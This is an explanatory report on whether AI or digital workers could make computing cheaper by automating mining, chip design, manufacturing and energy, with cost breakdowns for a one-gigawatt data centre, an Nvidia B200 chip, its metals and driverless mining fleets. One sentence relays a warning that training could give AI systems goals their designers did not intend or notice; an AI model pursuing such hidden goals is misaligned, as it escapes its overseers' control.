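# Automating mining, chip design, chip manufacturing and solar power, and what cheaper computing would mean for economic growth

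## What is the claim that digital workers could make their own computers cheaper?

A digital worker is software that does a job a human would otherwise do. Software needs a computer to run on, so the number of digital workers depends on how many computers exist, and the cost of employing one depends on the cost of computing. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suggested that digital workers could take over the work of making computers, and so make computers cheap and plentiful enough to run many more digital workers. If he was right, an economy could manufacture its own labour, and it might grow much faster than any economy on record.

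Computing is the work that computers do, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations. A computer's speed is the number of operations it performs per second, written FLOP/s ("floating-point operations per second"). Today's digital workers run mostly on AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which come in modules with their memory. The price of computing is the full yearly cost of owning and running the hardware, including electricity, divided by the number of operations it performs that year.

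### The footnote and its four inputs

The argument appears in a few lines of a footnote to *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay that Karnofsky (2021) published on his blog, Cold Takes, on 27 July. Digital people, in the essay's sense, are computer simulations of particular people, detailed enough to react to events as the originals would. The essay's economic claim is that copying them could set off explosive growth, and the footnote answers the obvious objection that digital people have no bodies.

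Karnofsky concedes that, depending on what robots exist, digital people might be poor substitutes for humans in jobs that rely heavily on physical ability or on meeting biological humans in person. But he argues that explosive growth does not require them to do every job. He thinks they could do everything needed to increase the supply of computers, and more computers would mean more digital people.

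He then lists what is needed to make more computing power: raw materials (mostly metal), research and development (R&D) to design the computers, manufacturing to turn the materials into machines, and energy. Digital people, he writes, "could potentially make all of these things a great deal cheaper and more plentiful". They could do the R&D entirely virtually. Robots could in principle do all the mining, with digital people designing and instructing them, and all the manufacturing too. Solar panels improve with R&D and are made in factories, so good enough design and robot-driven manufacturing could make energy radically cheaper.

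The Cold Takes footnote is carefully worded and contains no figures. Karnofsky calls R&D and manufacturing the two major inputs into today's cost of computing, but he introduces each judgement with "my sense". These judgements matter because the saving from automating an input depends on its share of the cost, and anyone can check them against what an AI chip costs to make. The phrase "in principle" also leaves open when suitable robots might exist and what they would cost. The footnote seems best read as a conjecture, though the list it gives is useful.

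A fifth item on the list is space exploration. Karnofsky notes that raw materials, energy and "real estate" are all super-abundant beyond Earth, and that digital people could make use of them by building spaceships, along with robots to put up solar panels and computer factories. Unlike the other four items, this one mainly increases the number of computers that could ever exist and has little bearing on the price of the next one.

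### Robots in place of bodies

R&D is the only one of the four inputs that is desk work. Digital workers would need robots for mining, manufacturing and making solar panels, so the argument depends on whether they could operate robots. In a companion piece, *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky imagines a digital person who receives signals from cameras and microphones and sends signals back to move a robot's hand. Humans can generally learn to control implants this way, and he thinks it very likely that digital people could learn to control robots.

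*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) makes a fuller case for AI systems. (Damon Binder works at Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, so he is not entirely independent.) He argues that remote work, taken as a whole, already demands real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, so an AI that could do every remote job would have the skills to operate machinery. He thinks the hardware has been good enough for decades, since industrial arms have surpassed the human arm in precision and force for over half a century, and people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. In his view, cheap and competent control was missing. He reckons that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The arithmetic is right (it would take 1,000 hours), but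 it leaves out maintenance, electricity and the computing that controls the robot.

The inference from desk work to factory work is plausible, but nobody can test it until an AI system does all remote work. Binder writes that current systems are not close to this and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. He is less worried about any tasks that machines still cannot do. He argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people, because workers whom machines had replaced elsewhere could do the remaining task. This assumes those workers can learn the task, which could take years in a specialised trade.

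Without robots, the process would probably stall. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes how extra intelligence without robot bodies would eventually stop being useful, perhaps when everybody already has a hundred experts checking each small decision. Another AI chip would then earn less than it cost to produce, so nobody would have a reason to build it.

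### The loop, step by step

1. The world's computers run a certain number of digital workers.
2. Some of these workers design chips, direct robots in mines and factories, or improve solar panels.
3. Their work makes the inputs to computers cheaper, or lets suppliers deliver more of them each year.
4. Manufacturers then build more computers than they otherwise could have.
5. The larger stock of computers runs more digital workers, some of whom go back to step 2.

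The number of digital workers is N = C/c, where C is the combined speed, in FLOP/s, of the computers available to run them, and c is the speed that one worker needs.

For simulated people, c is very uncertain. The *Digital People FAQ* cites a report whose best guess for matching a human brain is 10^15 FLOP/s and whose high-end estimate is 10^22. In 2021 about $10,000 bought 10^14 FLOP/s, so one digital person would have needed roughly $100,000 of hardware on the best guess and $1 trillion on the high-end estimate. This uncertainty affects when the loop could start and how many workers there would be far more than it affects the form of the loop, because ten times as many computers run ten times as many workers whatever the value of c.

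Karnofsky's footnote is about C, the hardware, but better software can also increase N by lowering c. AI improving AI algorithms is a feedback loop that 80,000 Hours treats as separate from the loops that run through chips and robots.

Reinvested revenue can also drive the hardware loop. In an illustration from 80,000 Hours, a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run does the work of a human knowledge worker and brings in $20 or even $200 an hour, and its owner spends the proceeds on more chips. With margins like that, the stock of computers could grow quickly even if computers didn't get cheaper, as long as manufacturers could keep up with orders.

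None of this shows that the loop would be strong. Its strength depends on step 3, the empirical step. If doubling the number of workers assigned to the supply chain cut the price of a computer by 1% and didn't increase yearly production, the loop would exist but hardly matter.

### Why copying workers changes growth

The reason to care about such a loop comes from *The Duplicator*, an earlier essay in the same series. In it, Karnofsky imagines a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies whoever steps into it, and works out what it would do to an economy.

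In standard economic models, total output depends on labour, capital (machines, energy sources and almost everything else that isn't labour) and productivity, which is how much a given amount of labour and capital produces. People add to output both by supplying labour and by having ideas that raise productivity. Suppose two people live on two units of food, and each has an idea that doubles the harvest. There are now eight units, enough to feed eight people. If the population grows to eight and each person has an idea that multiplies the harvest by only 1.5, the result is about 205 units. Output grew fourfold in the first round and more than 25-fold in the second. Growth sped up because ideas raised output, which supported more people, who had more ideas.

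Karnofsky thinks that models of this kind fit the last 5,000 years of economic history reasonably well, though he acknowledges that this is still debated. Growth has stopped accelerating in the last few hundred years, which he attributes to the demographic transition, after which people had fewer children as they grew richer. More output then made people richer instead of increasing the population, which broke the feedback loop. A machine that turned output into adult workers would restore the loop by letting output increase the number of workers again.

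Karnofsky gives a second example in which duplicating a person takes 10 units of output. A hundred people produce 100 units, enough for 10 duplicates, and have five new ideas, which raise productivity by 5%. The next year begins with 110 people producing 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in all. Growth starts modestly, but the numbers in his spreadsheet eventually become too large for the program to display. When the population grows only exponentially, the spreadsheet runs for about a thousand years without this problem.

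In the essay, Karnofsky qualifies the claim in two ways. Ideas may get harder to find, in which case progress speeds up only if the population grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. Natural resources must also set a limit eventually, although he thinks the economy could double every year or even every month before then. Some of the speed-up doesn't need new ideas. Binder assumes no new technology and still gets much faster growth, simply because an economy that can build workers is no longer short of them.

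The Duplicator is imaginary, so Karnofsky could simply stipulate that each copy has "some noticeable cost". For digital workers, the actual cost depends on computing. Copying the software costs almost nothing, but each additional copy running at the same time needs more computing, and the cost of that depends on materials, R&D, manufacturing and energy. If computers stay expensive or slow to build, more output will do little to increase the number of digital workers, however clever they are.

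### From simulated people to AI systems

Nobody knows how to make a digital person, and Karnofsky expected advanced AI to arrive first. He applies the same argument to AI systems that could automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he coined the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for such systems. They could be as easy to copy as digital people and could also run at different speeds, so the loop in which ideas lead to more workers, who produce more ideas, would apply to them too. This part of the argument doesn't depend on whether they are conscious. Karnofsky says in the *Digital People FAQ* that digital duplicates without consciousness could still be enormously productive.

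A faithful simulation of a mining engineer can do what the engineer can do, more or less by definition, but people have to find out task by task what an AI system can do. Karnofsky thought the AI of his day was too narrow to do everything involved in having new ideas and getting itself copied more efficiently, so innovation still depended on the slowly growing number of humans. By August 2026, Binder could point to AI systems that had produced original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and to researchers at the leading AI companies who had largely stopped writing their own code. These are gains in R&D, and they are much weaker evidence of what AI can do in mines and factories.

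Estimates of the brain's speed don't carry over to AI systems either, since an AI system need not imitate a brain. The amount of computing an AI worker requires has to be measured, and it changes with the software. An AI system also might not have a human character. Karnofsky warns that training could produce systems with goals their designers didn't intend or notice. This is mainly a safety concern, but it could also affect how far people are willing to let such systems run a mine or a chip factory.

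### Cheaper is one thing and more plentiful another

Karnofsky's phrase "cheaper and more plentiful" combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that automation would lower the price of a computer. The second is that it would raise the number of computers manufacturers can build each year.

The effect of a cheaper input on a computer's price depends on the input's cost share, the fraction of the computer's total cost that goes to it. If an input has a cost share s and its own price falls by a fraction d, the computer's price falls by a fraction s × d. Even if robots supplied an input with a 2% cost share for free, the computer would be only 2% cheaper. Halving the price of an input with a 40% cost share would make the computer 20% cheaper.

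Cost shares can be irrelevant to how many computers can be built. If every computer needs a fixed amount of each input, the number can be calculated without using prices. Dividing the yearly supply of each input by the amount one computer needs gives the number of computers which that input allows. The smallest result is the number that can be built that year, and the input that gives it is the bottleneck, however plentiful the other inputs are.

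Even a product with a small market, such as T-glass, can be a bottleneck for AI chips. T-glass is a glass-fibre cloth that keeps large chip packages from warping as they heat up. Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains* reports that every advanced AI chip package contains it and that one Japanese company, Nittobo, controls roughly 90% of the supply. Nittobo's record yearly operating profit is only about $104 million, according to tportal's *Bez ovoga ne mogu ni Apple ni Nvidia*, a Croatian report that relays the Wall Street Journal. Yet production takes special furnaces running at 1,600 to 1,700°C and years of accumulated expertise. As supply tightened, prices rose by 20 to 30%, and the wait for materials further down the chain went from the usual 8 to 10 weeks to more than 20. Li (2026), in *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens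 despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*, reported in November that Nittobo would need until fiscal 2029 to reach 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 capacity. Nittobo would spend about $127 million more on the expansion, which is a small sum for the AI industry.

Economists have found the same problem in whole economies. Hulten's theorem, a standard result, implies that a small change in an industry's efficiency affects total output in proportion to the industry's sales. American electricity production and the retailer Walmart each have sales of roughly 3% of GDP, so by this measure they matter about equally. But as EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* points out, one would expect a loss of electricity to do much more harm than an equal gain would do good. The theorem can fail when a shock is large. Energy sales are around 2% of GDP in normal times, but NBER's *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect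 the Macroeconomy* explains that oil's sales rise relative to GDP when its supply falls. An input's small share of costs when it is plentiful is therefore poor evidence that it will stay unimportant when demand for it multiplies.

Conversely, R&D can account for much of a chip's price without limiting how many chips are made. Designing a chip can cost a great deal, but a manufacturer can use the finished design for any number of chips.

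When buyers want more computers than manufacturers can build, they bid the price above the cost of production. If digital workers then made chip design or mining cheaper, computers would cost less to make, but their price might not fall until supply caught up with demand. Until then, most of the saving would go to the sellers.

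## What makes up the price of computing today?

An AI chip runs in a server, which is connected to thousands of others in a building with cooling and a very large power supply. The price of computing covers the chips, the rest of the equipment, the building and the electricity, so each item's share has to be calculated from the costs of a whole data centre.

### A one-gigawatt data centre

The research institute Epoch AI has modelled the yearly cost of a typical AI data centre owned and run by a big American cloud company. The computing equipment can draw one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The model assumes that the site uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, which are cabinets of 72 AI chips each, and gets all its power from the grid. In the May 2026 version, which Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier summarise in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the site costs $38 billion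 up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The full yearly cost is about $8.5 billion, 60% of it for servers.

No company has built exactly this site. Epoch warns that real costs vary with location, servers, financing and power supply. It also had to estimate some inputs, such as tax breaks, from incomplete public information.

The cloud company pays for its servers once and uses them for years, so Epoch has to turn the purchase into a yearly cost. It multiplies the purchase price by a capital recovery factor, which works like the yearly payment on a loan. The payment covers the purchase over the equipment's life and also gives investors the return they could have earned elsewhere. If the equipment lasts n years and investors require a return of r a year, the factor is:

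r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Epoch uses 0.24 for servers and networking equipment and 0.13 for the building, which lasts much longer. A billion dollars' worth of servers therefore costs $240 million a year, and a billion dollars' worth of building costs $130 million. (A five-year life and a return of a little over 6% would give 0.24, for example, and so would a slightly longer life with a higher return.)

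These factors give a rough breakdown of the remaining costs. Servers make up 60% of the $8.5 billion yearly cost, or $5.1 billion, which implies a purchase price of about $21 billion. To match Epoch's totals, the other $17 billion of capital must consist of about $3 billion for networking equipment and $14 billion for the building, including its cooling and electrical systems. Networking is then about 8% of the yearly cost and the building about 21%. Rounding in the totals could shift a few percentage points between the two, but together they make up close to 30%. Operation accounts for the remaining 11%.

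The total depends heavily on how long the hardware lasts. Epoch calculates that the yearly cost would be about $13 billion if the servers and networking equipment lasted three years, and $7 billion if they lasted seven. Owners may retire servers that still work because newer chips do so much more with the same electricity and floor space that the old ones are no longer worth running. Rapid progress in chip design therefore gives owners less time to earn back what they paid for the previous generation.

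According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts by December 2025. That is about 2 kilowatts per chip, so a one-gigawatt site would hold around half a million. On the figures above, each chip would cost its owner about $17,000 a year, or $2 an hour, whether or not it is in use. 80,000 Hours also used $2 an hour in its illustration of an AI worker that earns far more than it costs.

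Other estimates of the capital cost are similar overall but differ somewhat in their parts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* puts the cost of a typical large site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware and $14 billion is everything else. The $14 billion matches the figure above, so the estimates differ on the price of the hardware. With $30 billion of hardware, the yearly cost would be nearly $10 billion.

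Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimates that mechanical and electrical systems make up close to a third of the capital cost of a data center. According to its figures, cited in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, generators and turbines account for about 6%, transformers 5% and backup power supplies 4%. Much of what Epoch's model treats as the building is therefore factory-made machinery, which matters for any argument about automating manufacturing.

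### The electricity bill

Epoch's inputs are enough to calculate the electricity bill:

1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 per kWh ≈ $590 million a year

The overhead factor of 1.14 is the power the whole site draws divided by the power that reaches the computers, so cooling and electrical losses add 14%. The utilisation rate of 0.71 means the computers draw 71% of their maximum power on average. The price of 8.34 cents is an average of industrial electricity prices across American states in 2024, weighted towards states with more data-centre projects.

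Electricity is thus about 7% of the yearly cost, so free electricity would make computing 7% cheaper. The inputs would have to be badly wrong for electricity to be a large share of the cost. Epoch AI notes in its estimates for AI supercomputers that the average American data centre had an overhead factor of 1.43 in 2023. Using that factor would raise the electricity bill only to about $740 million. Doubling the electricity price would raise the site's yearly cost from $8.5 billion to about $9.1 billion. Cutting the life of the hardware to three years would add $4.5 billion a year, more than seven times the electricity bill.

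The Carnegie report reaches a similar conclusion using a model of a 100-megawatt site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that a doubling of electricity prices would reduce the site's value over its life by about $441 million out of roughly $10 billion, which is less than the loss from opening a year late. The two models are not fully independent, since Amelia Michael of Epoch commented on Carnegie's. Still, both imply that a data-centre owner should worry much more about delays in getting power than about its price.

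Maintenance, wages, land, taxes and water make up the remaining $0.3 billion of operating costs, under 4% of the total, so replacing every technician on the site with robots would save very little.

Owners could also make computing cheaper by keeping their chips busier. An idle chip costs almost as much to own as a working one, so the price of each operation falls as the same hardware does more work. If work rises in proportion to power use, raising utilisation from 71% to 85% would deliver 20% more operations for about $120 million of extra electricity, making each operation about 15% cheaper. That is twice the saving from free electricity, and it would require better scheduling software rather than new machines.

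### Inside the chip

Nvidia's B200, the AI chip in the systems that Epoch modelled, reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000. It costs Nvidia about $6,400 to produce, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Nvidia doesn't publish the cost of a single chip, so Epoch estimated it from the costs of the parts.

In a B200, two large pieces of silicon called logic dies do the arithmetic. The Taiwanese company TSMC prints them on round silicon wafers, which Epoch AI assumes cost $17,000 each. Dies this large often have defects, and Epoch's central assumption is that 60% work. The two dies together cost about $900, which implies that each wafer yields about 38 working dies.

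The dies need data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside them. At about $15 a gigabyte, the 192 gigabytes of HBM in a B200 cost $2,900, more than three times as much as the logic dies.

Advanced packaging, the step that joins the dies and the memory stacks into one module, costs another $1,100. This estimate is less direct than the others. Epoch took TSMC's packaging revenue, estimated how much came from Nvidia, and divided that amount by an expected 4.5 to 5 million modules.

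Packaging also sometimes fails, and nobody can recover the dies and memory from a failed module. If 80% of modules pass the final test, one fails for every four that pass, so each good module bears a quarter of the $3,800 cost of a lost set of dies and memory. That is $950, close to Epoch's central estimate of $1,000. Epoch's range for this loss is wide, from $420 to $1,700, because it considers success rates from 65% to 95%. The last $500 or so pays for the circuit board, power-delivery parts, assembly and testing.

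Epoch AI has since updated some of the inputs. Its *Methodology* for a later dataset on chip components puts the wafer price at $17,500, which would add less than $30 to the cost of a B200. It also reports that packaging success rates improved through 2025. At a 90% success rate, packaging losses would be about $420 and the whole chip would cost about $5,800 to make. These changes are small compared with the selling price of $30,000 or more.

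Memory's share of chip costs has grown as chips have come to carry more of it. Epoch AI estimates that across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, memory rose from 52% of component spending at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Over the same period, packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and logic dies stayed at 13 or 14%. Allowing for worst-case errors in all the uncertain costs, memory's latest share is between 54% and 73%, so it is the largest component even at the low end.

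The B200's breakdown seems to conflict with this, because memory's $2,900 is only 45% of the $6,400 total. Part of the difference arises because the later dataset counts memory lost in failed packages as memory, which would raise the B200's share to about 57%. The rest probably reflects newer chips. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with 141 in the older H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. At $15 a gigabyte, the B300's memory would cost about $4,300.

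Total spending on components for these companies' AI chips rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory made up roughly $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

### From production cost to selling price

At a price of $35,000, the middle of the reported range, a B200 sells for $28,600 more than it costs to produce. Some of this gap pays for Nvidia's R&D, some for its sales staff and administration, and the rest is profit. Karnofsky guesses that R&D is a major input, and whether he is right depends partly on how much of the gap goes to R&D.

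In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and kept 74.8% of it after paying for the goods sold (its gross margin). Operating expenses, which cover all R&D, sales and administration, were $9.2 billion, leaving an operating income (profit before interest and tax) of $77.5 billion. Out of every $100 that customers paid, about $25 went on producing the goods, $8 went on operating expenses and $67 was profit.

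R&D must have been only part of the $8 of operating expenses. In the same quarter of 2025, R&D made up $4.7 billion of Nvidia's $5.8 billion in operating expenses, according to its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q*. If the proportion was the same a year later, Nvidia spent about $7.4 billion on R&D, or a little over $6 of every $100 in sales. In the 2025 quarter, R&D took $8 of every $100. R&D spending has been growing quickly, but sales have grown faster.

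Nvidia's profit was high over the whole fiscal year to January 2026, not just in one exceptional quarter. Its operating income was $130.4 billion, or 60% of its $215.9 billion in revenue.

If the B200's gap of $28,600 splits the same way as Nvidia's overall gross profit, about $2,400 pays for R&D, $600 pays for sales and administration, and $25,600 is profit. This probably overstates the profit on the chips customers buy, because most come inside servers and cabinets with other components, on which Epoch expects Nvidia to earn less. The $2,400 is only a rough guide to the cost of designing the B200, because a company's R&D budget in a given year pays mainly for chips it will sell in later years.

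The $6,400 is what Nvidia pays its suppliers, so it also includes the profits and R&D budgets of TSMC, the memory makers and the companies that supply them.

### Where each dollar goes

The data-centre model and the chip estimate are consistent. Half a million chips at $35,000 each would cost $17.5 billion, about four-fifths of the $21 billion server cost. Multiplying each part of the chip's price by half a million and then by the capital recovery factor of 0.24 gives its share of the yearly cost.

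| Where the money goes | $ billion a year | Share of the yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's profit on the AI chips | 3.1 | 36% |
| Building, cooling and electrical systems | 1.8 | 21% |
| Other parts of the servers | 0.9 | 11% |
| Networking equipment | 0.7 | 8% |
| Electricity | 0.6 | 7% |
| AI chips: memory | 0.3 | 4% |
| Maintenance, staff, land, taxes and water | 0.3 | 4% |
| AI chips: packaging, including failed packages | 0.3 | 3% |
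| Nvidia's R&D | 0.3 | 3% |
| AI chips: logic dies | 0.1 | 1% |
| AI chips: circuit board, assembly and testing | 0.1 | 1% |
| Nvidia's sales and administration | 0.1 | 1% |
| **Total** | **8.5** | **100%** |

The dollar figures do not add up exactly because of rounding. The profit figure is the least certain. It would be about 30% if a chip sold for $30,000 and about 42% if it sold for $40,000, and bundling chips with lower-margin equipment could reduce it. A cloud company that designs its own chips, as Google does, would have a different breakdown.

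An independent estimate supports the smaller entries. Bernstein reckons that memory makers receive 3 to 4% of a data centre's capital cost, or $1 billion to $1.2 billion per gigawatt. Half a million B200s with $2,900 of memory each would contain about $1.45 billion of memory, which is close to Bernstein's estimate but a little higher.

Karnofsky seems to have been right about manufacturing. Without Nvidia's profit, the yearly cost would be about $5.4 billion. Making the chips, other server parts and networking equipment is about 44% of that, and the building is another third, much of it machinery. He also had reason not to count energy among his two major inputs. But his list omits construction, and building a data centre takes electricians, pipefitters and concrete as well as factory goods. Neither of Epoch's estimates lists raw materials separately, because the prices of components and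 buildings already include them.

His claim about R&D is harder to judge. Nvidia's R&D is only 3% of the yearly cost, or 5% excluding profit. Suppliers' R&D on memory, the manufacturing process and the machines in TSMC's factories would add to this. Counting only direct spending, though, R&D looks like a much smaller input than he supposed.

The best defence of his claim is that Nvidia's profit is largely a return on R&D. Nvidia can charge $35,000 for a chip that costs it $6,400 because few rivals can match both its chips and its software, which took decades of research and design. Anyone who could do the same R&D cheaply could compete with Nvidia and take away some of that profit. If the profit is counted as part of the price of R&D, then R&D is the largest input.

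But scarcity probably explains some of the profit too. According to Epoch AI, in 2025 Nvidia took about 69% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and 58% of TSMC's capacity for the kind of packaging AI chips need. A rival with an equally good design would still have to get memory and packaging. We can't tell from Nvidia's accounts how much of the profit comes from superior designs and how much from short supply. Cheap R&D would mainly threaten the profit from superior designs.

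### The long fall in prices, and the recent shortage

For about half a century, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. Buyers got more computing for their money almost every year. Hutcheson, in *Dr. Strange-AI-Guys, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, a commentary for the chip analysis firm TechInsights, calls this "the greatest bargain in history". By his measure, world spending on chips has stayed at a nearly constant share of GDP, below 0.3%, so chipmakers gave buyers almost all of the additional value without charging for it.

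Karnofsky's 2021 price of $10,000 for 10^14 FLOP/s gives a rough idea of how fast AI computing is getting cheaper. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI work, so at $35,000 a chip, the same speed costs about $1,600, roughly a sixth as much. If this drop took the four years to 2025, the speed that a dollar buys grew by nearly 60% a year. However, Karnofsky's figure roughly matches Nvidia's V100, which came out in 2017. Counting from then, the growth was more like 25 to 30% a year, which seems the better estimate because it compares two chips when each was new.

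Even the lower rate compares the chips' maximum speeds, which they rarely reach in practice, and covers only the purchase price. Better chips don't make the building or the electricity cheaper, although a faster chip spreads their cost over more operations. Epoch's yearly cost per megawatt fell from $10.8 million in an earlier model with older Nvidia servers to $8.5 million in its May 2026 model, but Epoch also changed the size of the site and updated other prices, so the difference doesn't measure a trend.

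Chip buyers may now be getting a worse deal. Hutcheson writes that rising prices have become the main source of growth in the chip market, which is growing by only 11% in constant dollars. He attributes part of the increase to the shortage, but gives more weight to the end of Moore's law and the rise of the largest cloud companies as buyers. Average prices can also rise because customers are buying larger and more capable chips, so higher chip prices don't necessarily mean that each operation costs more. If a new chip costs 50% more and does twice the work, the price of an operation has fallen by a quarter.

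There are strong signs that buyers expect memory supply to stay tight. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion and then $390 billion over two quarters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. It also expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the following quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). More expensive memory would explain the drop, but so might the cost of starting production of a new generation of chips.

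Higher memory prices need not make AI chips much more expensive. If the price of memory rose by half, a B200 would cost about $1,800 more to produce, including the extra loss on failed packages. That would raise the production cost by 28%, but it is only about 5% of the selling price. Nvidia could absorb it and still make a very large profit. A memory shortage does more harm by limiting how many chips Nvidia can sell than by raising the cost of each chip.

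The shortage affects customers who rent computing more directly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that, at mid-2026 prices, a new 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the B200's generation) brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Based on Epoch's figures, a site that size would cost its owner about $70 million a month. The owner receives about $5 for a chip-hour that costs $2 to provide, although the rent should fall as the chips age and better ones appear. An employer of digital workers who rents the hardware therefore pays a profit to the data centre's owner on top of Nvidia's profit.

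## Would robotic mining make computers cheaper?

Karnofsky puts raw materials first on his list of inputs and suggests that robots could in principle do all the mining. Robots already do much of the driving and drilling in some mines. How much robotic mining could lower the price of a computer depends on how much the metal in it is worth.

### The metal in a computer

In *From FLOPs to Footprints*, Falk, Kluge Corrêa and colleagues (2025) measured the elements in an Nvidia A100, an AI chip released in 2020. They took it apart, ground up the pieces and dissolved them in acid. They found 32 elements weighing about 1.5 kilograms in total. Copper made up 1,374 grams, followed by iron at about 45 grams, tin at 20 grams, silicon at 13 grams and nickel at 11 grams. The chip also contained 0.04 grams of gold.

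About 1.3 kilograms of the copper was in the heatsink, the block of metal that carries heat away from the chip. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) similarly finds that heatsinks and circuit boards account for nearly all of a graphics card's contribution to metal depletion, while the processor and memory account for most of its carbon footprint. Most of the metal is therefore in simple parts rather than in the processor and memory, which require most of the difficult manufacturing.

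Copper cost a little over $13,300 a tonne in January 2026, then a record, according to Mugglehead's *S&P Global predicts major rise in copper demand brought on by AI*. At that price, the copper in an A100 is worth about $18. The gold, platinum and palladium together weigh 0.3 grams, so even at $150 a gram they would add only $45. The other metals are worth a few dollars at most. If a B200 contained three times as much of each metal, its metals would be worth roughly $200, which is about 3% of its $6,400 production cost and 0.6% of a $35,000 selling price.

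Silicon is cheap too, even after purification. The chip industry association SEMI (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped 12,973 million square inches of silicon wafers in 2025 for $11.4 billion, or 88 cents per square inch. A blank 300-millimetre wafer, the standard size, has an area of about 110 square inches, so it costs about $96 on average, though wafers for advanced chips probably cost more. TSMC sells a wafer for about $18,000 after printing chips on it with its 3-nanometre process, according to an analyst's estimate in *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer* (Tom's Hardware). The two logic dies in a B200 use about $5 worth of blank wafer.

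Almost all of the difference pays for what happens in the factory. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* that each 5-nanometre wafer in 2020 used up $4,235 of the factory's capital, more than 40 times the price of a blank wafer.

Servers and buildings contain far more metal than chips do, but most of it is ordinary. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, a standard server weighs 15.8 kilograms, including 12.3 kilograms of iron and its alloys and about 1 kilogram of copper. AI servers are heavier, but there is little data on them. Data centres also need copper for cables, transformers and cooling. The research firm S&P Global estimates that they use 30 to 40 tonnes of copper per megawatt, and up to 47 in China, where operators install more backup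 systems, according to Mugglehead.

The one-gigawatt site in Epoch's model would therefore hold 30,000 to 40,000 tonnes of copper, worth $400 million to $530 million, or 1% to 1.4% of the $38 billion the site costs to build. This excludes steel, aluminium and concrete. Binder estimates that mining makes up roughly 4% of the supply chain behind investment goods in general. The share is probably lower for a building full of expensive chips, so 4% seems a reasonable upper limit.

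Robots can save only the labour portion of the cost of raw materials. If wages made up a third of that cost and robots did all the work for free, a data centre would cost 1.3% less to build, assuming the mining companies passed on the whole saving.

### Driverless trucks, drills and trains

Automation has gone furthest with haul trucks, which carry rock out of open pits. In May 2023 nearly 1,600 driverless trucks were working in surface mines worldwide, 975 of them in Australia, according to S&P Global (2023). By 2025 the total had passed 3,800 and China had overtaken Australia, the industry magazine MINE reports. A robotics researcher whose centre helped develop Caterpillar's truck told MIT Technology Review that mines are easier for driverless vehicles than public roads because they are already highly regulated.

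The mining company Rio Tinto runs more than 130 driverless trucks and 40 driverless drills in the Pilbara, an iron-ore region of Western Australia, according to Pitts in the trade magazine Skillings. Its trains run without drivers too. Skillings also reports that a controller in Perth can plan the work of up to eight drills at several mines from one console.

In an earlier assessment, Rio Tinto reported that each driverless truck worked about 700 more hours a year than a truck with a driver, and that costs were 15% lower. Skillings cautions that these figures are old and specific to the sites. They also come from the company itself, and the 15% seems to refer to the cost of running the trucks, which is only part of the cost of a tonne of ore.

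Copper matters more to chipmakers than iron ore does, and some copper mines also use driverless trucks. Pitts reports that Freeport-McMoRan has converted a whole fleet of 33 trucks to driverless operation at its Bagdad copper mine in Arizona.

The largest driverless electric fleet is at Yimin, an open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia. Hauling coal is much like hauling ore for the metals in computers. Trials began there in April 2020 with converted diesel trucks, and 100 battery-powered trucks without cabs entered service in May 2025, according to the trade publication Mining Technology. Automated stations swap their batteries in about five minutes, and the fleet has worked at −48.5°C.

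The mine used to need about 300 trucks and 1,200 drivers to run day and night. Its director says in China Daily's *Green unmanned mining trucks help Inner Mongolia slash emissions* that each driverless truck does 20% more work than one with a driver. Mining Technology gives the same figure for 2024, before most of the electric trucks arrived, so it may describe the converted diesel ones. If it holds for the new fleet and the loads are similar, 100 driverless trucks can replace about 120 of the old 300. The plan is to have 300 driverless trucks within three years, according to electrive's *China launches world’s largest fleet of autonomous electric mining trucks* (2025).

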